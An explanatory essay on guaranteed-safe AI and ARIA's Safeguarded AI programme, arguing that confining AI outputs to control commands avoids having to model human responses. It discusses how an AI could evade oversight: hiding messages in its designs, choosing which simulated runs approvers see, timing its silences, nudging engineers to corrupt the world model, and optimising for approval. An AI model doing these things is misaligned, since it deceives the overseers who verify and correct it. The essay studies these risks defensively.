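# Confining AI outputs to control commands to avoid modelling human responses

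## What guaranteed-safe AI is and why human responses are hard to model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposed designs for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their behaviour, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that their actions injure someone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want powerful AI systems to meet the kind of standard that already applies to aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they doubt that testing alone can achieve this. Tests can reveal faults, but they can't show how a system will behave on inputs that nobody tried. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months beforehand.

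A guarantee of this kind needs a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, and people are the hardest part of the world to describe mathematically. One response is to confine the AI's outputs to control policies (rules that map sensor readings to machine commands) or the commands themselves, such as a valve position or a battery's charging rate. Machines carry out these outputs and nobody reads them, so the guarantee needs no model of how a reader would respond, although what the machines do still affects people.

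### World model, specification and verifier

Every design in the family has three parts. The world model mathematically describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier uses the world model to work out what an output would lead to, and checks the result against the specification.

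Suppose an AI controls a large battery that stores power for an electricity grid. The specification might require that the chance of a cell overheating in any year stay below one in a hundred thousand. The world model would contain equations for how the cells' temperature and charge respond to the charging rate and the weather, and the verifier would have to show that the AI's control policy keeps the risk under the limit. In many designs the AI also supplies a proof certificate, which is data that lets a simple program confirm the guarantee. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking one takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only the checker.

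The same paper formalizes this. A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because designers often do not know the right probabilities, and a set lets them represent that uncertainty without inventing a number. The specification ψ assigns to each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which in simple cases one can read as the probability of an acceptable outcome. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) lies in some permissible set, such as the numbers from 0.99999 to 1.

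The verifier establishes a fact about a modelled world, and that fact carries over to the real one only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple rule for how model error weakens the guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and one command per second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The rule is pessimistic, since it counts every error in the model as a failure of safety, but it gives a sense of how good a model has to be before a long-running guarantee is worth much.

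Under their definition, the world model should also include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too many possibilities. So if the specification forbids injury, and an output can lead to injury through somebody's decision, the world model should include that decision.

### Outputs and outcomes

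A verifier can check some properties without a world model, using only a specification of what the AI may output for a given input. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of adversarial robustness, which roughly means that a tiny change to an input, such as a few altered pixels in a photograph, does not change the system's answer. But Dalrymple argues that no physical kind of safety can be specified this way, because the harm happens in the environment, after the output has left the system.

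A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens is a borderline case. It needs hardly any world model, though someone had to use knowledge of the world to list the pathogens. But a designer who cares about injuries or blackouts generally has to write the specification over outcomes, meaning what happens in the world as a result of the system's output. Checking such a specification requires a description of how outputs lead to outcomes, and how demanding that description is depends on what comes between the output and the outcome.

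Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a healthy adult may take up to four grams of paracetamol a day. Most readers will be fine, but the same answer may seriously harm someone who is also taking a cold remedy containing paracetamol, or someone with a damaged liver who overlooks the word "healthy". Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful chatbot advice as their example of a specification that is hard to write, because whether advice turns out badly can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful. That would shrink the world model, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is also a hard problem.

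Suppose the battery controller issues a command to charge at 40 kilowatts. The power electronics set the current accordingly, and the result depends on cell chemistry, cooling, wiring and the load on the grid. Engineers have equations for these factors and can take measurements where the equations are inadequate. Writing safety specifications for automatic controllers is routine, and engineers who build robots and drones already prove that a control policy will keep a machine inside a safe region.

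### People in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will in many cases have to include human behaviour. They find it "dubious" to presuppose a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

A model that predicts how people will respond to any message must predict what an engineer will design after reading a problem statement and what a lawyer will write after reading a contract. A program that can do this can do the engineer's and the lawyer's work. A designer who uses such a model to verify one powerful AI therefore has a second one inside the verifier, and needs a reason to trust that one too. The designer also cannot give up interpretability to gain accuracy. In Dalrymple's scheme, every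 proof assumes the world model is correct about what can happen, so teams of people must audit it.

Arguably, hardly any application needs a complete model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. Their sketch of a self-driving car includes models of the people around it, which may only need to cover how fast pedestrians walk and how drivers brake. Modelling people gets harder as the range of things an output can make them do grows. A page of text can prompt almost any reaction, whereas the reactions to a car's position on the road are limited.

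Even the limited reactions shift over time. A car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. The paper raises the possibility that other drivers will become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the figure would no longer hold even though the car had not changed.

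Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this difficulty. The first is to use a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible human behaviours without probabilities, so the guarantee must hold for every behaviour in the set. The second is to model different parts of a system at different levels of rigour. They rank world models from 0, where there is no explicit model, to 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, and suggest that a designer might treat the sensors at level 5 while accepting a much lower level for social phenomena. Confinement extends the second suggestion. If the social part of the world model is the weak part, a designer can try to build a system whose guarantee depends on it as little as possible.

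They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model at all. They argue that an AI that could endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems too weak for verifying predictions of human behaviour, because it would show only that a neural network can contain a good predictor, and auditors need one they can read.

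It is easy to leave human responses out of a world model by accident. One of the applications in the paper is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its world model consists of a model of the human body and a model of environmental factors, with no mention of what a doctor or patient does with the recommendation. The agent's output is advice, so its effect depends on how they respond. A guarantee built on that model could cover what a treatment does to a body that receives it, but not what happens when a patient feels better and stops taking the tablets.

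### Two things called a human model

The phrase "human model" has two meanings in this area, and a designer who removes one kind of model may assume that both are gone. The first is the human-response model, the part of the verifier's world model that describes what people will do after an output reaches or affects them. The engineers who maintain the world model can delete it. The second is the AI's learned knowledge of people, which is whatever it picked up about human psychology in training. This knowledge is spread through the weights of a neural network, so no one can simply find it and remove it.

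The battery controller might begin as a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of the day. Dalrymple's plan was to turn such a model into a network that is easier to verify, by fine-tuning it, pruning it or distilling it into another network. Frontier models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and some of what they learn about people may survive the conversion, even if the world model contains only cells and cables. If the designer has also overlooked a path from the controller to a person, such as a free-text field in a maintenance log, the verifier will pass whatever the controller writes there, because the world model contains nobody whom the text could mislead.

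Conversely, a small network trained only on simulated battery data knows nothing about people. But if an operator reads its output on a screen and opens a circuit breaker as a result, the guarantee still needs a human-response model, because the output's effect depends on how the operator reacts.

Removing the learned knowledge is a separate task that depends on the choice of training data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and that learns only from mathematics and computer science. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world outside those fields, which would limit its potential for seeking power. They are probably mostly right, but some outside knowledge would still get in. The computer science literature includes work on interface design and phishing, which covers how people read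 screens and how to deceive them. The training scheme in the same paper also relies on large language models to index the literature and translate it into formal statements, and such models have usually been trained on far more than mathematics.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The programme behind Dalrymple's thesis is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, its first Programme Director, was also a lead author of the 2024 paper, so the programme is better seen as an attempt to build what the paper describes than as independent support for it.

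Dalrymple's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another, autonomous AI and keeps it within agreed limits. Frontier models would help people write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and supply the raw material for the controller. The aim was a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, with grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the candidates. The larger political hope was that if enough scientists came to believe frontier AI could be economically worthwhile while running only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, governments and companies might agree to use it only in this way.

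ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and has since reorganised them.

| Area in 2024 | What it was meant to show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | People and AI can write world models and specifications in a common language, with a checker for proof certificates | Continues as "Tooling", with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | A learned controller can have verified safety bounds and still outperform uncertified ones | Cancelled |
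| Applications | An organisation will run such a system in production | Continues, with cybersecurity first |

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes each certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, when composed with a world model, meets its specification. Composing the two means feeding the controller's commands into the model and the model's predicted sensor readings back into the controller.

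ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the area was meant to develop to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that he would have picked none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the area to tooling.

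The change to the applications area matters more for confinement. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, ARIA had launched this area to demonstrate a way of deploying AI "that would greatly reduce AI risks versus the general-purpose chat API" (an API is the interface through which other software uses a model). That is close to the idea of confinement, though ARIA does not explicitly make the point about human responses. ARIA changed course because it judged that the rapid advance of frontier AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A safer interface protects people only from the systems whose owners adopt it, and by 2026 anyone could use very capable models through a chat window.

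According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years before Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, took over in spring 2026. In a new thesis that May (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and she moved the emphasis to making society more resilient, beginning with secure software. It is unclear who directs the programme at the end of 2026. In mid-October, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed Ammann as Programme Director and Dalrymple as Technical Advisor. By late November, the team list still had Dalrymple as Technical Advisor but no Programme Director, although the announcement of Ammann's appointment remained on the page.

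ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding and is due to conclude at the end of 2027. ARIA has awarded £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it was still accepting proposals for more such work in early December 2026, with quarterly reviews and a separate team to attack whatever the funded teams verify.

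The plans still include physical control. ARIA names grid balancing among the domains where it might demonstrate its tools, and Ammann describes a certified system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, which is the kind of system that confinement requires. But ARIA has dropped its planned second funding round for cyber-physical applications, and only the first-round projects are sure to be completed. Ammann's thesis also allows for planning tools with certified recommendations, which can take effect only through a person.

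## The case for letting the system output only control policies

The case for confining an AI's outputs to control policies and machine commands has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The system's outputs reach the world only through specified machines, such as a power converter or a valve.
2. Engineering models predict, to within a known error, what those machines do and what physically follows.
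3. The people whom the machines affect either cannot change the outcome by responding, or a bound covers whatever they do in response.
4. So the verifier can check the safety specification without a human-response model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and a designer has to make them true for each system. Premise 1 depends mostly on how the system is built. The designer chooses which wires leave the box, and an inspector can trace them, although it is easy to overlook one.

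Premise 2 is ordinary engineering, but it isn't trivial. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann (2025) answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, not the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true, and that is enough for many guarantees. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation had no certified error bound, though, so a designer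 who wanted a guarantee would have to find one or add a monitor that detects when the real ball departs from the simulated one.

The argument depends most on premise 3. The other two premises concern hardware, which engineers can inspect, test and rebuild, but premise 3 concerns people and can reintroduce a human-response model. If a designer writes "technicians keep the door shut while the battery is charging", that sentence is a very short human-response model, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption. The premise is well supported when it assumes very little about people, ideally no more than that they can't do what is physically impossible. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the verifier still needs a description of everything people might do, even though it doesn't need to predict what they will do.

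### A test on a causal graph

A causal graph turns premise 3 into something a designer can check. The nodes of the graph are things that can vary, such as a command, a temperature or a decision, and an arrow from one node to another means that the one directly influences the other. The designer looks for every path that starts at the AI's output, runs through a person's mind (what they perceive, believe or decide), and ends at a harm that the specification forbids. For each such path, the design must do one of two things:

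- cut the path, so that at least one of its arrows no longer exists; or
- come with a guarantee that holds for every response in a stated set.

In the notation of the 2024 paper, let R be the stated set. Each r in R is a rule for what a person does given what they have perceived, and m_r is the world model with that rule filled in. If p is the highest acceptable probability of harm, the policy π passes when ψ(π, m_r) ≥ 1 − p for every r in R. The set assigns no probabilities to its members, so in effect the verifier checks the worst response in it. Where several people are involved, each r must include a rule for every person, because two responses that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. This is the nondeterministic model of human behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, applied only to the paths that the designer could not cut.

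Take a grid battery in a locked steel container, with a specification that forbids burns and electric shocks. Three paths are enough to show how the test works:

- charging command → current → cell temperature → fire → burn
- charging command → maintenance log → engineer's belief about the cells → new cooling setting → cell temperature → fire → burn
- charging command → current → hum of the fans → technician's belief that the battery is idle → open cabinet → shock

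A fire burns anyone standing next to it regardless of what they are thinking, so the direct path from current to fire can be modelled with physics alone. The designer can cut the path through the maintenance log by not letting the controller write to it. The hum is harder to remove, but the designer can fit a lock that opens only when the exposed metal inside has no voltage. R can then include technicians who try the door at any time and for any reason, and the risk of a shock is the same for all of them. R does not include a technician who attacks the lock with a crowbar, and including him would require a lock that can withstand crowbars.

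Households draw power from the same grid as the battery, which has to cope with the surge in demand when many of them boil kettles at once. The world model must include this human behaviour, but if the battery's actions don't affect when people make tea, the verifier can treat demand as an external input, like the weather. This stops being true if the battery's charging changes the price of electricity and customers respond to the price.

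The result also depends on what the specification forbids. If it forbade financial losses as well as injuries, the designer would have to block or account for the system's influence on every trader who watches the local power market.

### Where the idea comes from

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published an early version of this scheme in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: modelling the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. He suggested that the separation need not make a system weaker, citing MuZero, a game-playing AI that keeps such jobs apart and could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

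In a later comment, davidad explained that the powerful part of the architecture may propose a plan only as a much smaller policy network, accompanied only by an argument that this network is a controller that meets the formal specification when combined with the world model. People decide beforehand what the specification should say, with help from AIs that are no smarter than they are. A superintelligent planner therefore has no opportunity to persuade anyone that its plan is good.

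The original scheme would also have limited what the planner knew. Dalrymple wanted to discard the AIs that had helped to build the world model and train a new policy only in simulations run with that model, so the policy would learn no psychology if the model contained none. The 2024 programme thesis dropped this plan and proposed starting from a frontier model instead.

The architecture depends on several hypotheses, including that people can fully understand a sufficiently accurate world model, in the way they understand existing science, and that AI can speed up the checking of a policy against that model without being able to affect whether the check is correct. Dalrymple thought that if any hypothesis failed, it would fail visibly before deployment, so the project would flop rather than cause a catastrophe. He put the chance of the project working in time at about 30%. The design was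 not fully confined, since representatives of the people affected would read reports on each proposed policy and decide whether to deploy it.

Dalrymple later stated the principle more generally in a forum exchange with the AI safety researcher Joe Collman. He wrote that, until someone solves the problem of giving AI good values, it seems plausible that systems at "ASL-4" and above should influence people's minds only by achieving pre-agreed goals in the world. The label comes from Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels and roughly means human-level or superhuman ability. Under this principle, a controller could make people happier by keeping the lights on but could not talk to them. He added that enormous economic growth doesn't require the public to have direct access to general-purpose systems.

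Dalrymple's principle limits how an output may reach a mind, whether or not any harm follows, while the graph test restricts influence on minds only when it leads to a harm in the specification. A grid controller that achieved its agreed goal in a way that led people to do something dangerous would satisfy the principle but fail the test.

Collman took the principle to mean that a malicious superintelligence could manipulate people only indirectly, and he expected more from something called "guaranteed safe". He worried that a system might hide messages in the details of its designs, and he also asked how anyone could know that there were no other mechanisms.

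Any AI that achieves something will have countless small effects on what people later think and do. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, could not see how a specification could permit all of these effects and still forbid the AI to "propagandize to humans". Confinement partly answers this doubt because it restricts the AI's output channels rather than its influence, and an engineer can check whether a cable or a screen exists.

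The small effects also make the guarantee hard to meet. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis offers a sample specification: the probability that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below one in ten thousand. Taken literally, this would cover road accidents caused indirectly by a controller for a national grid. Tiny differences in how it runs the grid will change when a lift arrives and when somebody crosses the road, and over a year at least one person will probably be hit by a car that would otherwise have missed them. Someone else will be spared, but under the specification that doesn't offset the harm. If the world model included such effects, every controller would fail, even the harmless ones. The practical solution is to list the harms that the guarantee covers, such as shocks, fires and power cuts, and leave out road accidents, but buyers should know that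 this was a choice.

The most strictly confined agent in the 2024 paper interacts only with a theorem prover. It can only add proved statements to a library, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that it never gets to take an action that would meaningfully influence the real world. But the library is useless until someone uses it, and once mathematicians read it, the agent's output can again affect the world through its influence on them.

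### Worden's objection

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model has to include the human social world. He says nobody can build a workable theory of a large neural network, because the theory would be a list of billions of connection weights, so safety must come from an outer system that can veto the network's proposals. He considers some applications where this might work, including a self-driving taxi, a computer game and a program for specialist medical diagnosis, and finds that each faces a long list of "yes, but" objections. Many of these concern how people behave, so he concludes that the outer system must also be able to forecast human behaviour.

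Worden doesn't think this will be easy. A good physical theory applies within fairly precise limits, explains a lot of data with few assumptions, and usually makes predictions. He finds that theories in history, psychology and economics generally do none of these things, and that a good theory of human behaviour might well imply that people are unpredictable.

He is probably right about the systems he mainly has in mind, language models and the agents built on them, because their outputs go to people. But he accepts that a purely physical world model could catch a robot's unsafe actions, and objects that this covers very little of what people want from AI. That objection concerns how useful confinement is, not whether its logic is sound. One of his own examples supports the logic. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails, so its safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields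 and beaches. Restricting an AI to a non-social channel, an output path that ends in a machine and that no person reads, simplifies its safety case in much the same way.

The taxi is the hard case for confinement because pedestrians, other drivers and saboteurs all react to it, even though it outputs only steering, braking and acceleration. The designer can't prevent these reactions and has to account for a set of possible responses instead. Worden concedes that something like this is possible. Social theories may support only broad probability distributions over what people will do, but an AI system can compensate by being more conservative about which actions it allows. Ammann defends guaranteed-safe AI similarly, preferring a model that includes too much to one that leaves something out.

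However, too broad a set of possible human responses can stop the system from doing anything useful. If the set includes a pedestrian who may leap in front of the taxi at any instant, the only safe policy is to stay parked. davidad expects the most likely failure of his approach to be this one, an AI that does nothing. The set has to include the ways people actually respond while still being narrow enough for the system to act. Worden's doubts about social science are a good reason to expect that no such set exists for some applications.

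### Does an AI need to know about people to be overseen?

A separate dispute concerns what the AI learns about people. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind debated it in February 2021. Two years earlier, Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar had urged caution about human models, partly for reasons to do with auditing. By 2021 Garrabrant's main reason was oversight. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of them telling whether an AI thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. If so, it is safer to keep the AI from thinking about people at all.

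Shah agreed that an AI that models people is closer to manipulating them and would be harder to oversee. But he thought avoiding human modelling would have too great a drawback, because the easiest way to teach a machine to reason well is to let it learn from people and have them comment on both its answers and how it reached them. Such comments contain a lot of information about the people who make them. Shah guessed that they would multiply what a physics AI learned about humans by ten, though he admitted he had made up the number. Without them, the AI would have to learn to reason by a process like evolution, and it might end up reasoning in ways that nobody could follow.

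He was also more worried about the approach at higher levels of ability. A physics AI somewhat smarter than people would probably know too little about them to deceive them. A vastly smarter one with its own goals might want more resources and very quickly learn about the people who controlled them.

Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and that he wasn't satisfied with either, so researchers should keep working on both. Shah still would not have put resources into the approach without human models. They agreed that the task matters, and Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

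The drawback that worried Shah is smaller for a confined controller than for a general scientific AI. A charging policy can learn from simulated results without human comments on its reasoning, and the verifier checks only what the policy does. This works because someone has specified what the battery must not do. Nobody has a comparable specification for open-ended scientific work, where human judgement of the AI's reasoning may be the best check available.

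### Which valuable tasks fit

One critic, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship, complained in a comment on Ammann's reply that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI argue for its feasibility and its importance with different domains in mind. He said they discuss feasibility in closed, well-understood domains, leaving out things like natural language, but justify its importance by saying that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees, when most of that AI works in open domains. He acknowledged that the two claims often come from different people. He also called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Someone replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. That was fair at the time, but ARIA has since cancelled the part of its programme meant to produce a certified learned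 controller.

The first half of the complaint is true of confinement, which is a proposal for closed domains. Whether that matters depends on how much valuable work those domains contain. Dalrymple looks for applications in which scientists already understand the phenomenon, small disturbances don't make the predictions unreliable, an existing controller provides a baseline, and mastery would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Many of the tasks listed in Dalrymple's thesis would suit confinement, but others produce advice rather than control policies.

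| Task in the 2024 thesis | What carries out the output | Fit with confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time power dispatch | Generators, batteries and switches | Good, if prices and operators don't react |
| Allocating radio channels in mobile networks | Transmitters | Good |
| Medical device control | The device | Good for the device, but patients may react to what it does |
| Autopilots | Engines and control surfaces | Good until a pilot takes over |
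| Robots in human environments | Motors | Partial, because people nearby react |
| Supply chains | Warehouse machines, but also drivers and buyers | Partial |
| Clinical trial design, epidemic planning, R&D planning | Researchers and officials | Poor, because the output is advice |

Some tasks in the middle of this range may still be manageable. davidad suggests robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, and that speak to people only from a highly structured script. The script is still a channel to people, but if it contains only twenty sentences, people can study how listeners react to each one, which nobody could do for everything a chatbot might say.

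According to the thesis, systems with quantitative guarantees should also yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI while the restriction lasts. This figure comes from a simple game in which two rivals each choose either safe design or mainstream AI. Payoffs run from 0 for a catastrophic accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well, and Dalrymple assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of an accident. In his example of a successful programme, the restriction lasts ten years and safe systems yield 16.9% of the unconstrained value. If both sides choose safe design, each expects a payoff of 0.66. A side that defects expects 0.51, so neither gains by defecting. But if one side has already chosen mainstream AI, the other expects 0.28 from doing the same and only 0.08 from staying with safe design. An agreement to use safe design would therefore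 be stable, but only if each side trusted the other to keep it.

In this model the income from safe systems matters less than one might expect. The thesis computes the fraction of value that restraint preserves as

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where α₀ is the fraction earned during the restriction, T is its length in years, and γ = 1/1.0533 is the annual discount factor. With T = 10, α is about 0.59 even if α₀ is zero, because most of the discounted value comes after the restriction ends. Mutual restraint would still beat defection, by roughly 0.59 to 0.50. The assumed risk of an accident matters much more. If it were below about one in three, defection would pay better even with safe systems earning 16.9%.

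The 5% is a threshold in a bargaining model, not an estimate of what confined AI can earn. It also counts decision-support tools, which confinement excludes. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually run on solutions to problems specified so tightly that only one answer is correct, which would leave a boxed AI no room to hide anything in it. That figure is a share of the whole economy, not of AI's value, and a unique answer may still be a design that people read before they build it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for control policies alone.

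### Dalrymple's views in 2026

By the time of that interview, Dalrymple had changed his mind about much of the surrounding argument, but not about the engineering. He still described unsafe AI as "kind of like uranium", to be put inside a containment vessel that makes the whole arrangement safe and useful. In the version he described, the AI works inside a sealed coding environment and must prove that its product meets certain criteria before anyone takes it out and deploys it. The product is software, perhaps with small neural networks that each do a single job. It could be a control policy or a program that talks to people, so the vessel alone doesn't guarantee that the output is non-social.

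The emphasis on control had already weakened. In November 2025 he told ARIA that the programme's tools would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems, and would also serve software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge. One reason was that he expected AI to change society sooner than he once had, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems.

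He had also given up on the coordination that the original plan required, telling The Cognitive Revolution that China's drive to make its own advanced chips had ended any prospect of everyone agreeing to slow down. Meanwhile, his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. He had asked each new generation of models questions about wisdom, and in 2025 they began to answer well. He now expects many well-meaning AIs to form a coalition against the dangerous ones, using formal proofs to establish trust among themselves. He warns others not to rely on his evidence, which he says he can't transfer to them.

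This weakens one motive for confinement, the fear that any very capable AI will try to manipulate whoever it can reach. It doesn't affect the four-step argument, which doesn't depend on the AI being malicious. A well-meaning controller can still overheat a battery, and a guarantee about its advice would still require predicting what the reader does with it. Dalrymple now encourages people to hold long, curious conversations with frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier principle unless one shares his belief that training is already making those models good.

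## Listing every path from the system to people

A designer can apply the causal-graph test only to paths that somebody has drawn. If nobody notices that the controller's error messages end up in an engineer's inbox, nobody will deal with that path. The work therefore starts with an inventory of everything the system produces, whether or not anyone meant it as a message. For each item, the designer asks:

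1. Who can perceive it?
2. What can that person then do?
3. Do the AI's choices alter its content?
4. Did anyone train or select the AI on that person's reaction?

People perceive many things not intended for them, such as a log file open on a colleague's screen. Their possible actions depend on their powers rather than their instructions, so an operator with a disconnect switch can disconnect a battery at the wrong moment even if the manual forbids it. The timing of a message is part of its content, because even a message with fixed wording conveys information if the AI decides when to send it.

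Training can turn accidental influence into optimised influence. If engineers train an AI on how often an approver says yes, it will tend to produce plans that get approved, which may not be the safest ones. Selection can do the same without any training. Suppose a company tries three controllers for a month each and keeps the one that operators complain about least. It may have picked the best controller, or the one whose faults operators are least likely to notice. The risk is lower if nobody has trained or selected the AI on people's reactions, although a controller that began as a frontier model may still have learned a lot about people.

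### A controller for 40 batteries

Suppose a grid company uses an AI to run 40 large batteries. Every five minutes the controller sends each battery a setpoint, the rate at which it should charge or discharge, for a total of 11,520 a day. The AI also plans the next day, and an approver accepts or rejects the plan. While the controller runs, an operator in the control room watches the batteries and can disconnect any of them. Many local households are on flexible tariffs, so they pay less when electricity is plentiful and may charge their cars then. The specification forbids fires, electric shocks and power cuts.

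The approver, the operator and the households are the obvious people in this example. Asking the questions above adds the technicians who service the batteries, the engineers who maintain the world model and whoever investigates when something goes wrong.

The designer then gives each path one of four treatments:

- **Cut it**, so that nobody perceives the item any more. Setpoints can go straight to the power converters, with no copy on a screen.
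- **Fix its content in advance**, so that people still perceive it but nothing the AI does can change it. A printed card with each battery's temperature limit is an example.
- **Bound it**. The content still varies with the AI's choices, but the designer proves the guarantee for every response in a stated set, or limits how much the path can carry, which engineers measure in bits.
- **Model the human response**, so that the verifier relies on a prediction of what people will do.

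It makes sense to try them in roughly this order, because the later ones require more knowledge of people, and the last requires the model of human responses that the designer hoped to avoid. Cutting a path also has drawbacks, since removing a display that could mislead an operator also stops the operator from seeing that a battery is overheating.

| Path | Who perceives it, and what they can do | How the AI's choices alter it | Treatment to try first |
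|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | Nobody, if the link ends at the converters | The AI chooses them | Cut any copy that a person could read |
| Day-ahead plan | The approver accepts or rejects it | The AI writes it | Bound it, or else model the response |
| Proof certificate | A program checks it, and the approver acts on the verdict | The AI writes it | Cut the text and bound the verdict to pass or fail |
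| Operator's display | The operator may disconnect a battery | Setpoints change the readings | Fix the layout and bound the rest |
| Alarms | The operator may disconnect a battery | Setpoints change the temperatures that trigger them | Fix the wording and thresholds, and bound the rest |
| Logs | Technicians and investigators change settings or rules | The AI's actions fill them | Cut free text and bound the rest |
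| Error messages | Engineers change the software | The AI's failed attempts trigger them | Fix a list of messages and bound which one appears |
| Proposed changes to the world model | Engineers accept, edit or reject them | The AI writes them | Cut them during operation; otherwise bound them or model the response |
| Visible physical effects, and prices | Households shift their demand, and technicians approach the batteries | Setpoints cause them | Bound them |
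| Silence where someone expected a message | The operator may assume that all is well | The AI may cause or prolong it | Have separate hardware send a regular signal |

Several rows need two treatments. Even if an alarm's wording is fixed, the controller still affects when it sounds by affecting the temperature. Regular signals from separate hardware stop the AI from choosing when to go silent, but the operator may still draw the wrong conclusion when that hardware fails.

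### From set-up to incident review

A claim that an AI outputs only control policies usually refers to the system in operation. People also deal with the AI's outputs when they set the system up, approve it and investigate its failures, so each of these phases needs its own list of paths to people. ARIA's programme, for example, aimed to produce controllers but planned human interfaces for all four phases. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis devoted one technical subarea to these interfaces and another to how groups of stakeholders would decide which risks to accept.

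During set-up, engineers build the world model and find out what people want from the system. Dalrymple planned tools for eliciting formal goals from stakeholders, auditing and editing scientific models, and working with AI modelling assistants. The assistants would suggest models, propose patches to inconsistent data, and discuss parts of a model with people in threads similar to those programmers use to review code.

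In the battery example, an assistant might propose deleting a month of high temperature readings from battery 17, on the grounds that the sensor was faulty. If the engineer wrongly agrees, the world model will underestimate that battery's temperature, and the verifier may pass policies that overheat the battery. Verification can't catch this because it relies on the world model, which the engineer has already changed on the AI's advice.

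Error messages are a path to people that is easier to overlook. In Dalrymple's plan, the software that checks proofs would return a counterexample or an informative error message whenever a proof failed. The messages go to a training loop, but engineers who debug the loop will read them too. Dalrymple and colleagues say a core feature of guaranteed-safe AI is that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world, but a proof the verifier rejects can still reach an engineer through the error message.

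In the approval phase, people would review the proven guarantees and sample trajectories, which are simulated runs that show how the system might behave, before making a go/no-go decision. If the AI picks ten runs out of ten thousand, it controls what the approver sees, even though every run is genuine. The company can prevent this by drawing the runs at random with a seed that the AI cannot influence. Dalrymple's thesis contains a similar safeguard for one type of certificate, which records a randomised calculation. The checker confirms that the random numbers match a verifiable outside source.

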